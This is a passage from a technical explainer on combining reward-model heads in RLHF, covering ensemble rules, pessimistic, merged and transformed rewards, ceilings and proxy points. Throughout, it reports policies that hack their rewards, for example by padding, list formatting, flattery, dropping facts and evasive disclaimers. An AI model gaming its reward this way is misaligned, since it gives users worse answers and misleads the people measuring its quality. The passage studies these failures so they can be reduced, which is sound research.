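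For best-of-*n*, the policy wrote up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The ensembles reached gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average single head with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. The gold score never started to fall under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

PPO was harder to control. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single head needed a weight of 0.2 to achieve this, which reduced performance. With noisy labels, the variance between heads grew about 2.5 times during PPO under the mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. This fits the idea that a policy trained on the mean drifts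 towards responses that some heads score too highly. Ensembles of four and five heads performed about equally well in most cases, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

The design favoured ensembles in one respect, because the gold model both supplied the labels and evaluated the results, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The heads could err because of their small size, noisy labels or their random seeds, but a human bias they inherited would not count as an error, since the gold model would share it.

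### Heads with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used human-labelled data and more varied heads. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models differed only in their random seed, which set their initial parameters and the sample of text they were trained on. The team then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 heads per task and size. A *pretrain ensemble* takes five heads from five different pretrained models. A *finetune ensemble* takes five heads from the same pretrained model, as Coste and colleagues did.

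The 25 heads were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest heads averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more once a policy optimized against them. When one of these heads chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88, against 0.67 for a random summary. Heads with different pretraining gave the same choices 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent gain was error that they did not share. Heads with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, so they shared about half of that error.

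The next table shows how often the chosen response beat one from the unoptimized policy, according to a larger reward model. All the heads have 3 billion parameters.

| Heads and rule | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single head | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |
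| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The minimum did better than a single head but worse than the mean in both kinds of ensemble. The only exception was with the smallest heads on Reddit summaries, where the minimum did slightly better than the mean.

This may be because the minimum is noisier than the mean. If five heads make independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, their mean varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.45σ. Their minimum has a standard deviation of 0.67σ, so it ranks responses less reliably. It is also 1.16σ too low on average, but this does no harm if the shift is the same for every response. The minimum has an advantage when disagreement is concentrated in a few bad responses that fool most of the heads, as in the example with ten heads.

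For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues report results for the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, but not for the minimum. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't stop it, and the clearest failures came with the smallest heads. On assistant replies, the team halved the KL penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.025, which gave the policy more freedom to raise its training score. The larger reward model's average score then fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for the policy trained on a single head, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean of a finetune ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the mean of a pretrain ensemble. With the largest heads, cutting the weight further to 0.01 slightly lowered the score for single heads but raised it for both kinds of ensemble.

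These figures may be too favourable, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the heads. The team also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data, to compare responses. This comparison showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point.

### Errors that every head makes

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the trained policies that all five heads of a pretrain ensemble had rewarded. With the ensemble, the share of assistant replies formatted as lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data it was about 8% among both preferred and rejected answers, so the labels gave little reason to favour lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the original post. When the heads scored news summaries for factual consistency, the summaries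 became shorter and left out numbers. Ensembles helped only slightly on that task, and the team suspects that every head rewards short answers because they are such a simple way to score well.

They ran these tests with the mean, but the minimum has the same limitation. Write each head's score as

rᵢ = *q* + *c* + *u*ᵢ

where *q* is the response's true quality, *c* is an error that all heads share and *u*ᵢ is head *i*'s own error. The minimum is then *q* + *c* plus the lowest of the individual errors. The shared error raises the minimum by exactly *c*, as it does the mean, and leaves the variance unchanged. Suppose a third answer in the ten-head example has a true quality of 0 but fools every head into giving it 2. Its mean and minimum are both 2 and its variance is 0, so it beats the sound answer under all three rules.

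Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no formula for combining the heads' scores can correct an error that every head shares. If a response's true quality rises by some amount and every head's error falls by the same amount, the scores don't change. A good answer that the heads score correctly can therefore get the same scores as a bad answer that every head scores too high by the same amount, so the two can't be told apart by the scores or by the disagreement between heads.

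More heads help only with the errors they don't share. If the errors of *J* heads are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, the mean is as accurate as the mean of

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent heads. With a correlation of 0.5, five heads are worth about 1.7 independent ones and ten are worth about 1.8. No number of heads gets past 2. Afrin and Shihab also show that, if large errors are rare enough, the amount by which best-of-*n* can overstate the quality of its choice is bounded by a quantity that grows with the square root of log *n*. Going from *n* = 16 to *n* = 12,500 raises the bound by a factor of about 1.8.

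Detecting an error that all the heads share takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as an exact check of the answer, or extra assumptions about the errors. If the outside judge is imperfect, subtracting its noisy estimate of quality from every head's score makes the judge's own error look like one that the heads share. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the heads. The covariance between the two sets of estimated errors then leaves out the noise in both measures.

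Eisenstein and colleagues suggest why the heads agree in these cases. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between good and bad, but they underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can move a policy into regions where all the heads extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### One formula behind the three rules

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty began as separate heuristics. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one formula. It treats a response's score as uncertain, with a probability distribution *p* over its possible values. For an ensemble, *p* gives each head's score equal weight.

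They then imagine an adversary who wants the response to look as bad as possible. The adversary may replace *p* with another distribution *Q*, but must pay β × KL(*Q*, *p*) for the change. (This β is a price and has nothing to do with the β in the overoptimization curve.) The *effective reward* is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = minimum over *Q* of [average of *r* under *Q* + β × KL(*Q*, *p*)]

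Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives the adversary's best choice:

*Q*(*r*) = *p*(*r*) e^(−*r*/β) / *C*, where *C* = E[e^(−*r*/β)]

Here E stands for the average under *p*. This *Q* moves weight towards the lowest scores. The logarithm of *Q*/*p* is −*r*/β − log *C*, so the adversary's payment comes to minus the average of *r* under *Q*, minus β log *C*. The first part cancels the average score in the total, which leaves

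r̃ = −β log E[exp(−*r*/β)]

When β is very large, the penalty for changing *p* keeps the adversary from changing it much. The exponential is then close to 1 − *r*/β, so the logarithm of its average is close to −(mean of *r*)/β, and r̃ approaches the mean.

As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score. With *k* heads, the average of the exponentials is at most e^(−r_min/β) and at least 1/*k* of that. The effective reward therefore lies between r_min and r_min + β log *k*, so it converges to the minimum rule as β shrinks.

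The variance penalty follows if *p* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². In that case E[exp(−*r*/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/2β²), so

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For any other distribution it is an approximation that leaves out the skew and tail weight of the scores. The table below applies both versions to the padded answer that eight of the ten heads score too highly.

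| β | Exact effective reward | Variance penalty, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | −0.52 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 |
| 0.01 | −0.98 | −70.60 |

The exact reward never falls below −1, the lowest score that any head gives, because the adversary can only redistribute weight among the ten scores. The variance penalty has no such floor because it assumes a normal distribution, which gives some probability to scores far below any that the heads produced. A small β lets the adversary shift weight onto those scores, and below β = 0.3 the padded answer's reward drops below −1. At β = 1 the approximation gives too high a reward, because it does not account for the two dissenting scores lying far below the rest.

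Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, so λ no longer needs tuning. They do this for simplicity and note that the two quantities play different roles. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 when they tracked disagreement, and found that adding a KL penalty of 0.01 reduced it slightly further. At that weight, the formula gives λ = 50, which is 500 times the value they used. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may be making up for heads whose disagreement doesn't match their true uncertainty.

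The same work also derives an optimistic counterpart, β log E[exp(*r*/β)], by averaging over the uncertainty in the reward instead of guarding against an adversary. This version raises the reward of responses on which the heads disagree, so with β = 1 the padded answer gets 1.79, more than its mean of 1.4. The reason to prefer the pessimistic version is that training is expected to push the policy toward the heads' mistakes.

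Any rule that depends on the variance has to use an estimate from a handful of heads. For normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from *k* heads is √(2/(*k* − 1)). With five heads that is about 71%, so when the true variance is 1, estimates of 0.3 or 1.7 are not unusual. Ten heads reduce the error only to 47%, and reaching 10% would take 201. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because estimates of the higher-order terms are even worse. The exact formula, when applied to a few heads, is not pessimistic enough on average, and a single low score can dominate it when β is small.

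The paper is theoretical and contains no training runs, so its explanations of earlier experiments are hypotheses. One is that the minimum does badly when an ensemble is too small or its heads are too correlated, because it discards every score except the lowest. Correlation doesn't explain the gaps in Eisenstein and colleagues' results. On Reddit summaries, the minimum trailed the mean by 1.7 points in the more diverse pretrain ensemble but by only 0.5 points in the finetune ensemble.

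### Pessimistic and merged reward models

Another approach is to train a single reward model to be cautious. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly look for responses that it may overrate. In each round, a fixed policy writes 64 responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Training then lowers the scores of these selected responses relative to typical ones. It also requires the model to keep predicting the human preferences in the data, so a response keeps a high score only if those preferences support it.

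The team tested this on Reddit summaries with models of about 1 billion parameters. A larger language model compared the results with summaries written by people.

| Reward model used in PPO | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, PPO ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward model, but not the one trained on the pessimistic model. The pessimistic model's policy ended at a KL divergence of 114 from the starting model, compared with 9.2 for the ordinary model with the penalty, so a policy can move a long way without reward hacking. Quality improved by only 0.6 points over the usual method. The gain was larger when the policy was trained to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. The score on that task rose from 91.8 to 98.3, measured by the same model that had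 produced the training labels. Xu and colleagues didn't compare their method with an ensemble. And because their reward model must still fit the human preferences, nothing in its training pushes it to unlearn a bias that those preferences contain.

In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), policies first learned from a fixed dataset, then trained online against an ensemble of three reward models. Stronger conservatism in the first stage, which keeps the policy closer to its starting model, made reward hacking worse in the second. The paper attributes this to responses unlike those the heads were trained on. Because the conservatism was in the policy's earlier training, the result isn't direct evidence against the minimum rule.

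Ensembles also take a lot of compute to run, since every head must score every response. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, try to keep some of the benefit of several heads in a single network. They make eight copies, called experts, of certain layers of a language model and train them together on preference data. One expert is always active, and a router chooses among the other seven for each token. After training, they average the parameters of all eight into one set of layers, giving the always-active expert a weight of 0.75.

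Using a base model with 1.1 billion parameters, Fu and Xue compared policies trained on merged reward models with policies trained on ensembles of four heads. GPT-4.1 nano judged the responses. The best merged model used six routed experts per token during training, and its policy beat the minimum rule's policy in 28.3% of comparisons and lost 11.5%, with the rest tied. It won 23.9% and lost 13.7% against the variance penalty, and won 22.0% and lost 17.6% against the mean. A version with four routed experts won 11.8% and lost 17.1% against the mean. The mean did best of the three ensemble rules against both versions, as it did in most of Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-*n* tests.

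The merged model scored a batch of responses in 382 milliseconds, about the same as a single ordinary head, while the four-head ensemble took 1,544. But merging didn't stop overoptimization, and the gold score still declined after its peak. The baselines were weak. On pairs of responses labelled for helpfulness, the ordinary head picked the preferred response only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing. The three ensemble rules reached about 55% and the best merged model 57.6%. A merged model returns only one score, so developers can't use disagreement between heads as a warning.

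## Does taking the lowest score help when the heads measure different things?

An accuracy head and a tone head can give different scores, and both scores can be correct, unlike in an ensemble, whose heads all estimate the same quantity. When both are correct, the lower score reflects a real defect in the answer. Taking the minimum bases the reward on the answer's worst quality, so a high score on one head can't make up for a low score on another.

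In the running example, answer A is sound and polite. It scores 0.7 for accuracy and 0.6 for tone, so its minimum is 0.6. The minimum is 0.2 for B, which is flattering but wrong, and 0.3 for C, which is correct but blunt. Taking the lowest score therefore selects A, which no weighted sum could do. If more flattery raised B's tone score from 1.4 to 5, its minimum would still be 0.2.

Researchers in optimization use a weighted version of this rule called *Tchebycheff scalarization*. It measures how far each score falls short of an ideal value, multiplies each gap by a weight, and minimizes the largest weighted gap. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) applies it to language models to reach the concave regions of the Pareto front, where answers like A lie.

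### A common scale and a common zero

Taking the minimum compares the heads' scores directly, so it works only if a given score means about the same on each head. The table shows what happens to the example when the tone scores change but the accuracy scores don't.

| Change to every tone score | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | A |
| Doubled | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | A |
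| Tripled | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 | C |
| Divided by four | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.08 | B |
| Raised by 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 | C |

Doubling the tone scores cuts answer A's lead from 0.3 to 0.1. Answer C wins if the tone scores are multiplied by more than about 2.3, and B wins if they are multiplied by less than a third. Adding 1 to every tone score would not change the ranking under a weighted sum, but here it makes accuracy the lowest score for every answer, so tone no longer affects the choice. Developers therefore have to fix each learned head's zero point before taking the lowest score.

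One remedy is to rescale each head so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the lowest and highest scores seen so far in training. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which trains a model to rank lists of recommended items, uses the lowest and highest within each group of sampled lists. In the example, after rescaling within the group, A's lowest score is 0.27 and the other two answers each have a lowest score of 0, whatever the original units.

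Tchebycheff scalarization also needs rescaling. If the ideal is the best score on each head, the largest raw gaps from it are 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 1.1 for C, so B wins because its largest gap is the smallest. After rescaling, the largest gaps are 0.73, 1 and 1, so A wins.

Rescaling within a group also magnifies trivial differences. If eight responses have accuracy scores ranging from 0.70 to 0.71, the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1, just as if one were wrong and the other right.

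### When the lowest head blocks learning

When the reward is the lowest score, an answer that scores lowest on tone gets no extra reward if its accuracy score rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Only the lowest-scoring head provides a learning signal until its score rises above another. This can waste training if that head is unreliable or its score can't be raised.

Suppose a response deserves 0.7 for both accuracy and tone, but the tone head is noisy and gives it 0.2 or 1.2 with equal probability. The lower of the two scores then averages 0.45. Raising the accuracy score by 0.2 raises that average by only 0.1, because half the time the tone score is 0.2 and the minimum doesn't change.

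If the tone head instead gives every response to a prompt the same very low score, all the rewards are equal, and GRPO learns nothing from the group. Small variations can be worse. If the tone scores all lie between 0.09 and 0.11 and every accuracy score is higher, GRPO divides by this small spread, so differences in tone that may be noise affect training as much as large differences would.

With pass-or-fail heads, the minimum is 1 only if a response passes every check. If responses have a 50% chance of passing each of five independent checks, about 3% earn a reward, and 78% of groups of eight contain no rewarded response. Li and colleagues saw a version of this when they combined correctness with a head that rewarded negative answers. Only about 5% of the problems had a negative solution, and the smaller model's progress stalled.

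In their simplified model, the serious attempt and the easy shortcut each earn both points with probability η, so taking the minimum gives each an average reward of η. This removes the advantage the shortcut has under the sum but gives the serious attempt no advantage, so the outcome depends on which is more common at the start.

### Soft minimums

A *soft minimum* lets the heads with higher scores keep some influence. One version uses the pessimistic formula of Hahami and colleagues, −*T* log(mean of e^(−*r*/*T*)), to combine scores *r* for different qualities instead of several estimates of one quality. Raising the temperature *T* makes the minimum softer.

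| Temperature *T* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 (minimum) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Approaching infinity (mean) | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

At *T* = 0.1, A's reward is still well above B's, and a small rise in A's accuracy score now raises its reward by 27% of that amount. A further rise in B's tone score still adds almost nothing. Above a temperature of about 1.1, B gets the higher reward because the rule is too close to an average. The right temperature depends on the scale of the scores, so the scores still need a common scale when the minimum is softened.

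Smoothing also helps methods that follow the gradient of the combined score. The gradient of a hard minimum jumps wherever two heads tie for the lowest score. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) replaces the minimum with a differentiable approximation that is much easier to optimize. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026), which steers generative models towards better designs, improved the objective with both hard and smooth versions, but one variant of its method became unreliable at large steps with the hard ones. PPO and GRPO use the reward's value, not its gradient, so these jumps matter less to them than the missing signal from the other heads.

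A test on molecule design shows how much the combination rule can matter. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter language models to edit a molecule, improving its poor properties while keeping its good ones within set limits. With GRPO, they replaced the plain average of the scores with a geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores), which, like the minimum, falls sharply if one score is close to zero. With GDPO, they applied a soft minimum to the separately standardized scores.

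The table gives the share of molecules that improved as intended while the other properties held.

| Rule | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| Plain average | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Geometric mean (GRPO) or soft minimum (GDPO) | 39.7% | 37.3% |
| The same, with scores aligned by a sigmoid | 48.9% | 47.0% |

Training with the plain average made the model worse than it had been before training. The average similarity between edited molecules and the originals also fell from 0.58 to 0.35 under GRPO. The geometric mean brought it back to 0.58.

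The last row of the table adds a *sigmoid*, the S-shaped curve σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. For a property that needs to improve, the aligned score is 0.5 at the target and flattens on both sides. GDPO's standardization had already removed differences in scale, but the sigmoid added almost ten points, so some of the benefit probably comes from the flattening, which leaves little to gain once a property is well past its target.

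The policy satisfied more of its heads at once, but the molecules may not have been better by an outside standard, because the software that supplied the rewards also scored the final molecules. Gao, Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the software's predictions may be inaccurate.

In an earlier comparison on conversation, *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained separate heads for about a dozen principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, on judgements by GPT-3.5 Turbo. He then trained policies with PPO on several combinations of their scores, including a weighted sum, the minimum, a soft minimum, a lower quantile and a geometric mean. With GPT-2 medium as the policy, every combination clearly beat training on a single preference head, but the differences between combinations were indistinguishable from noise.

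In these comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better of two responses. This measures overall preference and could miss the benefit of a rule that mainly prevents very low scores on one principle. Some of the heads also agreed strongly with one another, which makes the rules' results differ less. The sycophancy head was an exception. It was the only head to get a negative weight when Williams fitted the weighted sum to human preferences, because people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic responses. A minimum has no weights to fit, so it would keep penalizing sycophancy even where people prefer it.

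### The log-sigmoid transformation

Another approach keeps the sum but first bends each head's scores, so that gains count for less as the score rises. The best-known version comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. For each head, they choose a reference score that stands for a good enough response to the prompt. They subtract it from the response's score, apply the sigmoid, take the logarithm and add up the results:

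R = log σ(r₁ − ref₁) + … + log σ(r_K − ref_K)

The formula follows from defining a "good" response as one that a person would prefer to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that preference is σ(*r* − ref), so each term is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on one criterion. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so if the judgements are independent, R is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on all criteria. When the KL penalty has a weight of 1, each response's probability under the best policy is its starting probability times this joint probability, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

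In the paper's example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two criteria. Another has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. The two responses have the same total raw score, but their chances of beating the reference on both criteria are 81% and about 45%. The transformed sum therefore makes the balanced response about 1.8 times as likely as the other, if they started out equally likely.

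The transformation also limits the reward for pushing a single head's score very high. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes a response ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely after the transformation. A learned head is unlikely to tell two such responses apart reliably.

Taking the minimum of the probabilities gives the correct probability that a response is good on all criteria if the judgements are as closely tied as possible. With two criteria, this means that anyone who approves of a response on its harder criterion also approves on the easier one. If the judgements are independent, the product is correct instead.

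The result still depends on scale. The next table applies the transformation to the three answers.

| Scores used | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, no reference | −0.84 | −0.82 | −0.90 | B |
| Reference 0.5 on both heads | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.31 | B |
| Reference 0.5, differences multiplied by ten | −0.44 | −3.05 | −2.15 | A |

In the second row, B's accuracy is 0.3 below the reference, which under the Bradley-Terry model still gives it a 43% chance of being preferred. By this measure, B is only slightly less accurate than an acceptable answer, and its high tone score makes up for that. Multiplying the differences by about 1.5 is enough for A to win. Multiplying them by ten lowers B's chance on accuracy to 5%, and then no tone score can make B win. So the transformation protects a criterion only if its head scores clearly bad answers clearly below the reference.

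When scores are far below their references, the rule behaves like an ordinary sum, because log σ(*x*) is close to *x* when *x* is very negative. A response 5 points short on both heads gets −10.0, while one that is 9 points short on one head and level with the reference on the other gets −9.7, so the more lopsided response scores higher. Gains on one head stop compensating for a shortfall on the other only once the first head's score has passed its reference, where further gains add little to the total.

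Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a 220-million-parameter head for each quality on Anthropic's dialogue data, then used both heads to train a small PaLM 2 model with PPO for 20,000 steps. A response counted as a success only if a much larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. For comparison, they tried nine weightings of the raw scores, with the weight on helpfulness ranging from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the best, which was 0.6 for PPO.

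The transformed sum produced more successes than this weighted sum at every distance from the starting model. It also did better in best-of-*n* sampling with up to 191 responses per prompt. Close to the starting model, where policies had little chance to exploit the heads, the team attributes the gain to better balance between the two qualities. Further away, reward hacking made the weighted sum's results worse, and the gap widened.

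The policy hacked the reward more when trained on the combined raw scores than when trained on helpfulness alone. It drove its harmlessness score very high, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and then exploited the helpfulness head more to keep its helpfulness score up.

The reference matters as much as the log-sigmoid. In a test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw score. With several heads, the references also act as weights, because a head with a low reference soon stops adding much and training concentrates on the others. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the heads, so shared biases would not have shown up as failures.

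### Other curves, and an independent test

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the log-sigmoid transformation against their own alternative in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, using one general reward model. Their method omits the logarithm and rewards a response with σ(*r* − ref), the probability that it beats the reference. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO, then compared its responses on the AlpacaEval benchmark with those of the model before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length and using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

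| Reward used in PPO | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores seen so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% |

Training with the log-sigmoid prevented the near-total collapse that followed training on the raw score, but the resulting policy did slightly worse than the starting model after adjusting for length. Without the adjustment, it won 53.8% of the comparisons. On held-out prompts, its reward kept rising while its win rate fell. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, it scored 4.82, above the starting model's 4.56 but below the plain sigmoid's 5.06.

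A plain sigmoid may work less well with several heads, because its slope is close to zero both far below and far above the reference. At 3 points below, as with B's accuracy in the rescaled example, the reward rises with accuracy at a rate of about 0.95 per point under the log-sigmoid but only 0.045 under the sigmoid. Training would then do little to improve a policy on a head where it scores very badly. Fu and colleagues didn't test this case. They also report that their method helps less under GRPO, and that it mainly keeps a good policy from deteriorating and has only a limited effect on the best performance reached.

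Economists face a similar problem when they describe how much a person values an extra unit of something, and their usual answer is a curve that is steep when the person has little and flat when the person has plenty. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, adapted such a curve. With a threshold *t*, the version they selected replaces a score *r* with

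2(*r* − *t*) below the threshold, and log(1 + *r* − *t*) above it

Each point below the threshold counts double, and each further point above it counts for less than the one before. With a threshold of 0.5 on both heads, the sums for the example are 0.28 for A, 0.04 for B and −0.06 for C. Applying the curve only to the accuracy scores makes B win by 0.80 to 0.78, because its inflated tone score still counts in full.

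Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on helpfulness and harmlessness, transforming only the harmlessness score. A larger Gemma model compared its responses with those of a policy trained on the plain sum of the two scores. The plain-sum policy showed obvious reward hacking. For example, when a user asked for hot dog toppings, it replied with pleasantries and a disclaimer that it wasn't a doctor.

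| Version of the curve | Harmlessness wins | Helpfulness wins |
|---|---|---|
| Full curve | 75% | 52% |
| Without the double penalty below the threshold | 88% | 7% |
| Without the flattening above the threshold | 65% | 60% |

These win rates leave out ties, which made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons for the full curve and 82% for the version without the double penalty. That version often avoided answering the question, which explains both its harmlessness and its poor helpfulness. The version without flattening beat the plain sum on both qualities, so much of the benefit seems to come from the heavier penalty for low scores. The team tuned the curve's settings on validation data and reports that the results are sensitive to them.

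## Can a ceiling on each head stop overoptimization?

The log-sigmoid and the economists' curve make a gain count for less once a head's score is high. With a *ceiling*, gains above a set score don't count at all. In the running example, suppose the developers add the two scores as before but count at most 0.7 points for tone in any answer.

| Answer | Accuracy | Tone after the cap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
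| A (sound and polite) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| B (flattering and wrong) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C (correct and blunt) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Answer A now wins, and extra flattery no longer raises B's score. Any cap between 0.5 and 1.1 gives A the win. With a lower cap, A's courtesy adds too little to its score and C wins, while a higher cap lets B win again. The heads don't need a common zero point. If the developers add 1 to every tone score, they can add 1 to the cap and the ranking stays the same. The sigmoid reward that Fu and colleagues tested is a soft ceiling of this kind, because it approaches 1 but never passes it.

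A ceiling on a head only removes the reward for scoring above it. In the mathematics run where accuracy fell to 9%, the format and length heads already had a maximum of 1 each, and the policy gave up accuracy to earn points within those limits. Capping a yes-or-no head such as format at 0.5 only halves its weight.

When a head's score can keep rising, the natural ceiling is its proxy point, the score above which higher scores go with lower true quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this idea in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. To their knowledge, theirs was the first study of overoptimization with combined reward models.

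### Finding proxy points one head at a time

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. They used about 35,000 lines for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing. Two heads compared the policy's line with the one in the transcript:

- The METEOR head is a programmed metric that scores overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing.
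- The intent head is a classifier that sorts lines into categories such as informing, questioning and directing. It gives 1 if the policy's line falls into the same category as the real one, and 0 otherwise.

The team used six other text metrics as a proxy for true quality. Three of them (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2) measure word overlap with the real line. The other three measure the variety of three-word sequences, the size of the vocabulary and the length of the longest output. The team rescaled each metric from 0 to 1, averaged each group of three, then averaged the two results to get an evaluation score.

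They chose these metrics so that the evaluation score would show overoptimization with both heads, and say they weren't trying to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether a training method avoids overoptimization in a case where it is known to happen, but not how common overoptimization is.

To find the proxy points, the team trained policies with PPO on each head alone, without a KL penalty, using five random seeds per head. The evaluation score peaked and then fell while the trained head's score was still rising, giving one proxy point per head.

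### Why correlated heads shift the peak

A policy trained only on intent may also change its METEOR score, so the peak in such a run depends on both heads. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Let *x* and *y* be the scores of two heads, both 0 at the start, and let true quality be

−(*x* − 1)² − (*y* − 1)²

Quality is highest when both scores are 1. Now train on the first head alone, and suppose the second head's score changes by *c* points for every point the first one gains, so that *y* = *cx*. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

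*x* = (1 + *c*) / (1 + *c*²)

| Effect on the second head | *c* | First head's score at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 |
| Rises half as fast | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Falls half as fast | −0.5 | 0.4 |

When the two heads' scores rise together, quality keeps improving after the first head passes its best value, because the second is still below its own. When raising one score lowers the other, quality peaks before they reach their best values. A developer who measured each head separately would therefore set both thresholds at 1.2 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, although the best value is 1 in both cases.

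To deal with this, Moskovitz and colleagues pooled the measurements from all ten runs and fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two heads' scores. They took the surface's highest point as the joint proxy point, and used thresholds of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. The joint point differed from the pair of values found one head at a time, and none of the individual runs had reached it.

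The team fitted the surface as a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, which has 66 coefficients, using 20 measurements from each of 10 runs. A surface this flexible can vary wildly where data are scarce, and the team ignored those regions when looking for the maximum. The maximum stayed in the same part of the plot when they used only five measurements per run. That is reassuring, but 50 measurements can't determine 66 coefficients by themselves, so the result also depends on the fitting procedure and on which regions the team left out.

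Correlation affects other ways of combining heads too. *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation* (2026) studies image generators that must include several concepts from one prompt, with a separate reward for each concept. In the baseline models, negative correlations between these rewards became more common as the prompts grew more complex. Such correlations may make some combinations of thresholds impossible to reach.

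Strong positive correlation causes a different problem for methods that try to remove it. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) *whitens* the heads' advantages before adding them, which means transforming them so that they are no longer correlated. With two heads weighted *a* and *b*, whitening makes the smaller weight negative once their correlation exceeds

2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²)

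For weights of 1 and 0.5, the limit is 0.8. Above it, training pushes the second head's score down even though the developers gave it a positive weight. In experiments on one task with three or four rewards, whitening led to a higher training reward than GDPO with every seed, but held-out accuracy was the same or lower. The secondary rewards in those runs were near-duplicates of the accuracy reward. The paper recommends merging such rewards or leaving them unwhitened, but it hasn't tested this advice.

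### From thresholds to a training signal

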